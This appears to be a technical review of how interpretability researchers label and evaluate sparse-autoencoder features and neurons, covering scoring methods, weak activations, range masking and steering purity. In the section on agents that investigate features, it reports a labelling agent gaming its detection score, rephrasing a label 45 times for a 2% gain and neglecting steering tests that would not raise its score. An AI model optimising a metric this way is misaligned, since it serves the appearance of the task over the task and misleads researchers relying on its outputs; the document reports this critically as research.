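$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\, h_i$$

An image ten times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much. Apart from small errors in estimating the means and standard deviations, the result is right on average as long as every image that matters has some chance of being drawn. The estimate varies least when qᵢ is proportional to the size of hᵢ, which is largest for images that both activate the neuron strongly and fit the label. The team didn't know which images fit the label until people had judged them, so it chose the probabilities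 using predictions from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

In the 2025 version of the study, this method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR, reports about 13 times fewer. The improvement depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was almost the same as with random sampling, but when it was nearly perfect, the error fell from 68% to 9% of the true correlation.

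Raters also make mistakes. The 2025 study estimated that they misjudged 13% of images, and the 2026 study estimated 23%. Even at 13%, a single rater who judged all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 that show the concept and wrongly mark about 6,500 that don't. The researchers therefore had several people judge each image and used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. In the 2026 version, this cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of three, for a total reduction of about 40 times.

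*Beyond Top Activations* uses the method to compare five ways of labelling neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which chooses concepts to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.21. CLIP-Dissect, an older method based on another image-text model, came second with 0.15. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, came last with 0.11 and 0.10, although MAIA is an agent that can generate and edit images to test possible labels. The researchers think these two methods produced labels that were too specific because they focused on the strongest activations.

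This supports writing labels from the full range, but the comparison favors the top-scoring method, Linear Explanations, because it picks its concepts using SigLIP and the figures above also use SigLIP to estimate the priors. With a prior that treats all images alike, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant for either classifier. Its lead over the other three methods remains significant.

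A correlation of 0.21 is also low, perhaps partly because the study allowed each label only one concept. In an automated version of the test on one of the classifiers, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with one concept per neuron and 0.38 with a weighted combination of several, which is consistent with many neurons responding to more than one thing. SAE features may be easier to describe. The researchers suggest that labels from top examples could work better for them, but they didn't test this.

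### Four scores instead of one

The *FADE* tests avoid relying on one number. Puri and colleagues give each label four scores.

Clarity compares a feature's activations on new texts, which a language model generates to fit the label, with its activations on random natural texts. If p is the chance that a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random natural one, clarity is |2p − 1|, so it is 0 when the two groups of activations have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

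The responsiveness test uses natural texts, including both the strongest activating examples and weaker ones. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label. The test discards partial matches, then uses the same formula to compare the activations of texts that fit the label with those of texts that don't.

Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit the label. It is low if other kinds of text activate the feature just as strongly. Purity describes the feature's inputs, unlike causal purity, which concerns the output. It also depends on the label, so a feature that fires on two unrelated topics can have a high purity score if its label names both.

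Faithfulness is the only one of the four that involves steering. The test changes the feature's activation by a range of factors, lets the model continue some random texts, and has another model rate whether the continuations contain what the label describes. If R₀ is the share that do when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

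Some broad labels that pass detection score low on clarity. For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are both high because natural texts about belts are rare and the strongest examples do contain the word. But a model asked to write about belts doesn't usually use that expression, so the feature hardly fires on the generated text, and clarity is low. Many SAE features score this way, with labels that are close to right but not precise enough to produce activating text.

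Model-written texts have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the cases the model happens to produce. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore warn that tests based on such texts favor labels that are too specific. A model asked for sentences with "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop", and the test would then not show that the label is too broad. Clarity works best alongside a test on natural text.

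A high simulation score doesn't guarantee high purity. Puri and colleagues looked at neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels came from an explainer trained to do well on simulation. Many of these neurons had low purity, and the 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the whole group. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, they compared Neuronpedia's labels with new ones that were still written from top examples but with better prompts. Average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69, while faithfulness stayed at 0.21.

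### Agents that investigate a feature

Someone studying a feature by hand can look at examples that activate it weakly, form a guess, write a sentence to test it and start again. In a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that works this way. It can sample texts from any part of the activation range, generate sentences that should or should not activate the feature, steer the model and score its own draft labels. They compared the agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline, on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the automated labels.

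On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. Labels by human experts, who could also test prompts and steer, averaged 58%.

Individual cases suggest that the test is partly responsible for the poor human result. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%. The human label added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If "so far" alone is enough to sort nearly all the texts correctly, adding two rarer phrases shouldn't lower the score by 38 points. The scorer probably had trouble applying the longer description, which also specified which word of each phrase activates the feature. A detection score measures how well a particular model can use a label, and a careful label with several conditions is harder to use.

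In contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that human-written labels for 100 features scored about the same as those written by Llama and Claude. But the experts in the later study wrote for a different purpose. They tried to include edge cases and effects on output, and neither raised their scores. A stronger scorer might handle qualifications better, but it would still check only whether the feature fires.

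The agent also adapted to the score. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. The buffer and food features seemed to call for this same approach, but Parkhamchuk and Payne are wary of it because every approach they tried drifted towards exploiting the test instead of describing the feature better. Choosing the label on one set of texts and reporting its score on another would remove the gain due to luck, but not the gain from wording that suits the scorer.

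### A good score says little about steering

Parkhamchuk and Payne also read Delphi's labels for 50 features and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong and three were unclear. The remaining seven described what makes the feature fire, when they thought the label should have described how the feature affects the model's next token.

Full-distribution scoring can't find those seven features, because simulation, detection, fuzzing, correlation over all inputs and three of the four *FADE* scores all test when a feature fires. A human expert labeled one of the features as anticipating a next token related to applications, and that label scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%. The agent had a steering tool that could have revealed effects on the output, but it rarely used the tool because steering results wouldn't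 raise its score.

Faithfulness does involve steering, but it measures only the largest increase in the labelled concept at any steering strength, not other changes in the text. A feature that adds the labelled concept along with two unrelated ones can therefore score as well as one that adds the concept alone. Paulo and colleagues built a separate score for labels that describe a feature's effect on output, and it had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

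## What a feature's weaker activations contain

If a label scores badly in the lower activation deciles, it may be too narrow, or the weak activations may have no pattern to describe. To find out which, someone has to look at the texts that activate the feature weakly.

### Anthropic's specificity test

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept in a feature's label is reliably present when the feature fires, a property they call specificity. They chose four Claude 3 Sonnet features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the label. They compared the ratings across activation strengths.

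Texts that strongly activated a feature all matched its label closely, but the match got worse as the activations weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

The researchers picked features with simple meanings so that the automated ratings would be reliable, and they don't present these features as typical. In ordinary features, specificity may fall faster as activations weaken.

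The test doesn't show how much text about the Golden Gate Bridge fails to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because generating text about a concept without bias is difficult. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time.

### Five possible reasons

Templeton and colleagues give five possible reasons why specificity falls and don't choose between them. More than one could be true of the same feature, but they lead to different predictions.

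Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. If so, weakly activating examples should be ambiguous, such as a sentence that describes a famous red bridge but hasn't yet named it, and the activation should grow as later words identify the bridge. A plain mention of Alcatraz doesn't fit this explanation well, because the landmark is unambiguous.

The feature may instead fire strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ideas. The weak examples would then be clear, and activation strength would fall as their similarity to the central examples fell. The San Francisco landmarks fit this pattern. The through-holes fit it only loosely, although something does pass through them.

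Another possible explanation is that the SAE merges concepts that the model represents separately. In that case, a larger or better-trained SAE should give the weak examples features of their own. This happens to some extent. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary and still fires weakly on other landmarks, so increasing the dictionary's size hasn't solved the problem.

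Interference between directions could have a similar effect. If another feature j is active at strength s, it contributes s**d**ⱼ to the activation vector, and this changes the input to feature i's ReLU by

$$s\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

With s = 20 and an overlap of 0.1, the change is 2, which may be enough to make feature i fire weakly when its own concept is absent. Such activations should appear when particular other features are strongly active, and disappear when someone subtracts those features' contributions from the vector. Templeton and colleagues suggest that interference may affect Sonnet itself, in which case a better SAE wouldn't remove it.

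It is hard to tell from reading examples whether a feature fires weakly because of interference or because the text involves a related idea. The features closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, so interference, too, would make it fire weakly on San Francisco landmarks. The two explanations may partly be the same if training gives related concepts overlapping directions because the overlap is useful.

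Finally, the label may be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly in weak activations. A new label written from the whole range of activations should then fit both strong and weak examples, as happened when the label for the "buffer" feature was widened to include "Buffy". Of the five explanations, this is the only one where a better label would fully fix the problem. In the other four cases, a longer label might list everything that activates the feature, but the feature would still respond to more than one thing or respond unreliably.

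### From nuclear weapons to war, and from tennis courts to tennis balls

Two studies from 2026 give examples in which the weaker activations have a recognisable subject of their own.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which fire on each token. One feature fires most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons", mostly in articles about nuclear weapons. At strengths between 1.58 and 2.02, it fires on "troops" in a passage about Afghanistan and Iraq, on "threat" in one about Pakistan, and on text about a prime minister's political plans. The paper describes these weaker activations as related to international conflict more broadly.

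A label about nuclear weapons would fit the strongest examples but be too narrow for the others. The feature may be this broad partly because the SAE has only 6,144 features to cover all the news. It may lack a separate feature for troop deployments, so the nuclear feature helps represent them too. A larger dictionary might have separate features for the two topics. The paper illustrates how content changes at weaker activations with a few snippets from two features, and doesn't measure how often this happens.

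The second example comes from images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied DINOv3, a vision model, using a variant of the SAE. Instead of searching a dataset for activating images, they used an image generator to make them. If p(x) is the probability that the generator would produce image x unaided, and s(x) is the feature's score on that image, their method aims to draw images with probability proportional to

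$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

When β is zero, the feature does not affect the images. Raising β favours images with higher scores while keeping them close to what the generator normally produces. Researchers can therefore sample a feature at many strengths, including those with few examples in a dataset.

For one feature, the low-scoring images show green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. As the score rises, a tennis ball appears and becomes prominent, while the surroundings vary more. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring images would label the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court.

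Zhou and colleagues present this as a single illustrative case. The score also differs slightly from activation strength, because it gives 30% weight to the feature's highest activation anywhere in the image and 70% to its average over all positions. A faint response across a whole court and a strong response to one small ball can therefore receive similar scores. The low-scoring images still have a clear theme, which would be surprising if all activations below the top were noise.

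In both examples, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, the weaker activations concern something broader than the strongest ones or something that usually appears alongside them. A label based only on the strongest activations would be incomplete but would still identify the right general subject. "Buffy" is different because it is related to buffers only by its spelling. Researchers selected all these examples to make a point, so they don't show which kind is more common.

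### Do concepts have their own ranges?

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that each concept has its own range of activation strengths within a neuron, so the neuron's moderate and strong activations mean different things. The claim is mainly about ordinary neurons, not SAE features. The concepts are the categories in labelled datasets, such as the four news topics in AG News or the 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry in DBPedia.

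For each neuron and concept, the researchers recorded the neuron's activation on many texts about that concept. The values usually formed a bell curve, and different concepts often had different averages. They then defined a concept's range as

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about that concept. If the curve is close to normal, this range contains about 99% of the values.

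Llama neuron 2587 is associated mainly with business news. Texts near the middle of its business range are about bank takeovers and company earnings. Those near the bottom include a stock exchange opening an office in Hong Kong, which overlaps with world news, and those near the top include software sales, which overlap with technology. The most typical business texts are in the middle, so a label based on the top examples would give too much weight to technology. The language model that identified these themes was given the category names and the part of the range each text came from, which may have biased it toward finding this pattern.

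Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, but this is far from true of every model they tested. They compared pairs of concepts and measured how much the neurons' activations overlapped:

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | AG News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 23% | 24% |
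| Llama 3.2 3B | DBPedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AG News | 18% | 28% |

On a third dataset, which sorts short texts by emotion, only 4% of the comparisons in Llama had an overlap below 25%, while 42% had an overlap above 75%.

The BERT and GPT-2 models were trained further on these classification tasks, while Llama received only a few examples in its prompt. Some of the separation may therefore come from training a model to sort texts into these categories. The results also come mostly from the second-to-last layer, and the concepts' ranges overlap substantially in GPT-2's early layers.

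### Does changing one range change only one concept?

If a concept has its own range, removing the activations in that range should remove that concept without affecting the others. Haider and colleagues tested this by comparing range masking, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the target concept's range, with full masking, which always sets it to zero. Both methods acted on many neurons at once (for Llama, 30% of the neurons in the chosen layer).

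Full masking and range masking should affect the target concept about equally, because the masked range contains nearly all of the target's activations. Any advantage of range masking should therefore be a smaller effect on the other concepts. In GPT-2 on DBPedia, both methods reduced accuracy on the target by about 80 percentage points, but accuracy on the other concepts fell by 15 points with full masking and only 1.5 with range masking.

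Llama's results were much worse. On DBPedia, both methods reduced accuracy on the target concept by about 99 points. Accuracy on the other concepts fell by 91 points with full masking and 66 with range masking, so removing one concept's range still removed most of the model's ability to recognise the others.

The same team tried range masking on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. With the larger of two dictionaries, which has about 65,000 features, they applied it to an average of 59 features per concept. Full masking lowered accuracy on the other DBPedia concepts by 17.5 points, and range masking lowered it by 9.8.

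*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, with a drop of 39 points on the target under either method. The two papers share three authors and give almost identical figures for it, so the two results count as one piece of evidence.

The newer paper also introduces a gentler method, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). Instead of deleting everything in a range, APP estimates how likely it is that an activation of strength a came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally common:

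$$\pi(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{target})}{\sum_m p(a \mid m)}, \qquad a' = (1-\pi(a))\,a$$

The sum runs over all the concepts, including the target. Suppose the target is sports, and a feature's density at strength 5 is three times as high on sports text as on the other three news topics combined. Then π is 0.75, and APP reduces the activation from 5 to 1.25. If a strength is equally likely under all four topics, APP removes only a quarter of the activation. APP doesn't change activations outside the target's usual range.

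Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with several other methods, including AURA, which reduces each selected feature by a fixed proportion regardless of its strength. For one 65,000-feature dictionary, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Method | News topic: target | News topic: others | Part of speech: target | Part of speech: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 67.4 | 7.1 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
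| Range masking | 67.2 | 8.5 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| AURA | 59.3 | 1.5 | 61.5 | 20.9 |
| APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | 58.1 | 27.8 |

On news topics, even full masking mostly preserved accuracy on topics other than the target, so much of the selectivity came from the choice of features. But full masking also did some damage that accuracy doesn't measure, reducing the model's average confidence in the correct answer by 43 points on the other topics, nearly as much as on the target. APP slightly raised confidence on the other topics.

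Range masking was barely selective on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. APP was more selective but still reduced accuracy on the other parts of speech by almost 28 points.

AURA reduces a feature without regard to its activation strength, yet it was more selective than APP on parts of speech and about as selective on news topics. Both methods compare the target with the other concepts, while range masking uses only the target's own distribution. This comparison seems to matter more than acting on particular strengths. Using strength does have one clear benefit, since APP caused the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in all 25 comparisons on Gemma.

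Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how well a feature's activations separate k concepts. If fᵢ is the distribution of activations for concept i, M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On news topics, average D was 0.37 for ordinary neurons and 0.71 for features in the 65,000-feature dictionary. Across datasets and models, removal tended to be more selective when average D was higher, with a correlation of 0.77 for methods that remove activations only partly.

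This is weaker evidence for separate ranges than it looks, because the correlation was still 0.66 for full masking, which can't use ranges. A feature also gets the maximum score of 1 if it fires for only one concept, so the measure reflects both whether concepts activate different features and whether they activate the same feature at different strengths.

So changing one range of a neuron's or SAE feature's activations doesn't reliably change only one concept. These experiments also remove activations from many features at once and test whether the model can still classify texts. They don't show what happens when someone amplifies a single feature while the model writes freely.

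### Are weak activations just noise?

If weak activations have little effect on the model, it may not matter much that labels describe them badly. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they say the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity at low strengths without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

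*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also treats low activations as less important, but it cites Anthropic's two SAE papers for this, so it isn't independent support.

The thresholding result is weaker evidence than it appears. If a feature's contribution is accurate and roughly independent of the remaining error, removing an activation of strength f adds about f² to the squared reconstruction error, so removing an activation of strength 1 adds about 1 and removing one of strength 8 adds about 64. The error would therefore rise only slightly even if every weak activation were meaningful. The threshold also increases specificity almost automatically, because it removes the examples that fit the label worst.

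Thresholding also applies only to the faintest activations. "Weaker activations" are all those below the small top group used to write labels, which is usually a far larger set. For instance, the nuclear weapons feature's activations on examples about international conflict are well above zero. Ignoring barely positive activations would be reasonable, but that doesn't justify ignoring the bottom nine deciles.

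One reply to Anthropic's view is that circuits may depend on weak activations. A circuit is a group of model components that together carry out some computation. Suppose a later component responds to the activation vector along a direction **r**. The SAE features contribute

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

A feature at strength 8 with an overlap of 0.5 contributes 4. Twenty features at strength 1 with the same overlap contribute 10 in total, so together they have more influence than the strong feature, even though each looks negligible by itself. Circuits could therefore depend on weak activations, but this example doesn't show that they usually do. The weak contributions might instead point in conflicting directions and mostly cancel.

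The masking experiments offer some indirect evidence. Haider and colleagues fully masked an average of 81 features per concept in a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 features, which raised perplexity by 9.5. Masking the same features only within the target concept's activation range raised it by just under 1. Most of the harm to general text prediction therefore came from losing activations outside that range. They had selected features that fire strongly on the target concept, so many of these other activations were probably weaker, but some may have been stronger.

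Steering demonstrations can't settle what a feature's weaker activations contain, because they often use strengths at or above the top of the feature's natural range. More relevant evidence comes from Oikarinen and Weng, who found that a vision neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect, although SAE features may behave differently.

### Effect per token and total effect

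Part of this disagreement comes from comparing the effect of each activation with the total effect of many. A strong activation can affect its own token much more than a weak one does, but the weak activations together can account for most of the feature's effect because there are so many of them.

Take the invented feature from earlier, which fires at strength 8 on 500 tokens and at strength 1 on 9,500. If e(f) is the size of the effect of an activation at strength f, the feature's total effect is

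$$T = \sum_t e(f(t)) = 500\,e(8) + 9{,}500\,e(1)$$

The share that comes from weak activations depends on how the effect grows with strength:

| Effect of an activation | Share of total effect from weak activations |
|---|---|
| None below strength 2 | 0% |
| Proportional to squared strength | 23% |
| Proportional to strength | 70% |
| The same at every strength | 95% |

In the first three rows, a strong activation affects its token more than a weak one does, as Templeton and colleagues say. But in the third row, the weak activations account for 70% of the total effect. So Templeton and colleagues could be right about the largest activations even if most of a feature's total effect came from weak ones.

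Someone who wants to know why a model wrote a particular word should look at the feature's effect on the relevant tokens, where a weak activation may have changed nothing. The total effect measures how much the feature contributes to the model's predictions overall, but a large total may consist of thousands of tiny changes in unrelated texts, none of which a reader would notice.

Researchers could measure this directly for a given feature by setting only its weak activations to zero, measuring how much the model's predictions change on a large sample of ordinary text, and then doing the same with only its strong activations. The total changes would show which group matters more overall, and dividing each total by the number of activations removed would give the average effect per activation.

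## Label accuracy and causal purity as two separate properties

A label that covered all of a feature's activations, including the weak ones, would still describe only when the feature fires. The effect of steering depends on what the feature changes later in the model, and a feature that changes several things at once will still do so after its label is corrected.

### Accuracy, purity and mismatch

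A label is accurate if the feature fires on all the text that fits the label and on no other text. Huang and colleagues state this as a condition on every text q in a test set:

$$f(q) > 0 \iff q \in L$$

Here f(q) is the feature's activation and L is the set of texts that fit the label. Real labels fail the condition on some texts, and precision and recall measure how often. These scores depend on the test set and on how people read the label. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 counts. The scores do not depend on the model's output.

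Causal purity concerns only the output. To define it, one needs a list of concepts and a way to measure each of them. Let gₖ(**x**) measure how strongly the output expresses concept k when the activation vector is **x**, for instance as the log-odds that the next words are about bridges. Steering at strength α along the decoder direction **d** changes this by

$$E_k = g_k(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}) - g_k(\mathbf{x})$$

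A feature is pure if steering it clearly changes one concept and leaves all unrelated concepts roughly unchanged. It is impure if several unrelated concepts change. If nothing changes, the feature is inert, and is neither pure nor impure. Purity doesn't depend on the feature's label, so changing the label doesn't make the feature purer.

Judging purity also requires a test for whether two concepts are unrelated. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender meet this definition because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian don't, because one word can't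 make both switches. A feature that makes text French is therefore not impure just because it also makes Russian less likely.

Label-effect mismatch is the difference between the actual effect and the effect that someone expects from the label:

$$M_k = E_k - \hat{E}_k$$

Most labels describe inputs, so the expected change Êₖ depends on the extra assumption that a feature firing on X also promotes X. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features separately for their input and output roles. Features with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

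### The four combinations

| | Pure effect | Impure effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate label** | Labelled "coffee"; fires on coffee and promotes coffee | Labelled "bridges"; fires on bridges but promotes bridges and formal prose |
| **Inaccurate label** | Labelled "Golden Gate Bridge"; fires on all landmarks and promotes all landmarks | Labelled "hazards"; fires on hazards and photography and promotes both |

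Real features are messier than the table's simplified examples. The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues steered seems to belong in the top-left cell, though a single completion isn't enough to rule out other effects.

A feature's steering effect can differ from its label even when the label is accurate and the feature is pure. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label about business competition would do well on any test of when the feature fires, but someone who steered with it would be surprised to read about war. The feature could still be pure, because war may be its only effect, though the paper uses the example as an illustration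 and doesn't test for other effects.

For an accurate label with an impure effect, the best evidence comes from Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they found the SAE feature whose activation correlated with it most, and fixed that feature at five times its maximum activation. They then used simple classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how far every concept value had moved. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in values of the other concepts:

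$$S = \frac{|E_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{k \neq \text{target}} |E_k|}$$

Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the training data. For a sentiment feature, the sum covers eight other values, such as past tense and science. A score of 0.25 therefore means that these eight values moved, on average, half as much as the target.

Judged by activations alone, most features were sensitive to only one concept. Each concept was spread over many features, so a label like "positive sentiment" would name the right concept but be too broad for any one of them. Some of the variety of effects in the output may be general disruption, because the researchers steered the features so strongly.

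The bottom left of the table has an extreme real case. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. The toy model sometimes packed two features into one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. An SAE entry aligned with such a pair activates for only one of the two features, because the encoder passes only positive values. Removing the entry has exactly zero effect on the other feature, but steering along the same line, with the right sign, changes that feature and very little else. A label naming that other feature would have zero recall and would still correctly predict the result of steering.

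The bottom right has no confirmed example. The hazards feature that Ronge and colleagues found would belong there if amplifying it promoted both hazards and photography.

### The effect of a small edit

If the steering strength is small, a first-order approximation gives the effect:

$$E_k \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla g_k(\mathbf{x})$$

The gradient ∇gₖ(**x**) is a vector of D numbers, each giving how fast concept k rises as the matching entry of the activation vector rises. Steering changes concept k by the strength α times the overlap between the feature's decoder direction and this gradient. For clamping, c − fᵢ(**x**) replaces α. A feature is pure if its decoder direction overlaps with the gradient of one concept and is at right angles to the gradients of all unrelated concepts.

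A large edit has little effect if the overlap is small. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the opening "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how informative their activations were for the task. Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter the size. The gradient approximation closely predicted both results. The researchers picked this example after seeing their main results, but across four models and their SAEs, the approximation also gave the right sign for 91% to 97% of single-feature deletions that had any effect.

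The approximation also implies that the effects of two features add up when someone steers with both. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects added almost exactly, even though each feature affected several concepts. So the features' poor selectivity didn't come from interactions between them. A single direction can be unselective by itself, because it can overlap with several gradients.

### Why one direction acts differently in different contexts

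The decoder direction **d** is the same for every token, but the gradient depends on **x** and on the rest of the text, partly because later neurons have thresholds. Suppose a later neuron applies ReLU to its input, and steering at strength 5 adds 2.5 to that input. In a text where the input was 1, the output rises from 1 to 3.5. In a text where the input was −3, the input rises only to −0.5, so the output stays at zero. Doubling the strength would raise that input to 2 and switch the neuron on, which is one way an effect can change with steering strength.

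Attention adds to the variation because later layers draw on different words in different texts. Models also rescale their activation vectors, so a steering vector of fixed size has less effect when the original vector is long.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how much a feature's steering effect varies with context. Duan added the decoder directions of several hundred features in four models, and compared each feature's effect on next-token scores in each context with its average effect. The measure was the cosine between the two sets of score changes, ignoring sign, so 1 means that a feature's effect lies along the same line in every context. In the groups of features that Duan tested on fresh text, the averages were 0.80 to 0.88 for Pythia-70M and 0.54 to 0.61 for GPT-2 small, but only 0.17 to 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama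 3.1 8B.

Stability and purity are separate properties. A feature that always promotes bridges and formal prose together, in the same proportions, is perfectly stable but impure. Duan therefore measured side effects separately, by counting how many later features each edit disturbed. In Pythia, the features that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly were more stable than the rest but did not clearly have fewer side effects, while in Llama the result was reversed.

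### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have just two dimensions. Moving along the first raises the score for bridge words, and moving along the second raises the score for a formal tone, by one point per unit in each case. A feature has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. Steering at strength 5 adds

$$5 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (4,\ 3)$$

That is 4 points of bridges and 3 points of formality.

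Suppose the feature's encoder weights are also (0.8, 0.6), with no bias. A casual text about a bridge, at (10, 0), then activates it at strength 8. A formal text about something else, at (0, 5), activates it at strength 3, and a formal text about a bridge, at (10, 5), activates it at strength 11. The top examples are all formal articles about bridges. An explainer would probably mention the bridges but not the formal tone, because that tone is usual in encyclopedias and engineering reports.

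| Label | Expected effect | Actual effect | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridges" | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| "Bridges and, more weakly, formal prose" | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (0, 0) |

The label "bridges" doesn't predict the formality, so that effect is surprising. An explainer that also received the weaker examples, which include formal texts with no bridges, could write the fuller label, which is more accurate and predicts both effects. But the feature would still add 4 and 3, so someone who wants bridges in a casual style still couldn't get them by turning it up.

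Removing the formality requires a different edit. If the dictionary has another feature with the direction (0, 1), also steering with it at strength −3 leaves (4, 0). The fuller label helps because people can see from it what they need to cancel.

Real models come close to this picture only at the last layer, where the probability of each next word depends on the dot product between the final vector and a fixed vector for that word. The log-odds between any two words are then a linear function of the final vector, so the first-order formula is exact and its gradient is the same in every context. Park and colleagues prove that a steering vector added there changes its target concept and no causally separable one if its dot product with the target's direction is positive and its dot products with the other concepts' directions are zero. The invented feature doesn't meet this condition, because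 its dot product with the formality direction is 0.6. The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but people usually steer earlier layers.

### Hard cases for the definition

A feature that promotes all landmarks can be pure even though it raises the odds of many different words, such as "Eiffel", "Alcatraz" and "Colosseum", because purity doesn't require a narrow concept. One way to check is to see whether steering makes landmarks more likely as a group while their odds relative to each other stay about the same. If bridges gain far more than towers, the feature is promoting something more specific than landmarks.

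Any set of effects can be described in a phrase, even "bridges or soup", so a description alone doesn't show that a feature represents a single concept. A single concept should also predict effects that nobody has checked yet. Someone who knows that a feature promotes three landmarks can guess that it will promote a fourth, but knowing that a feature promotes bridges and soup doesn't help them guess what else it promotes.

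Some features seem to help with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Amplifying a copying feature might promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A single description, "repeats the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt", covers both cases, even though the feature looks mixed when judged by the words it promotes.

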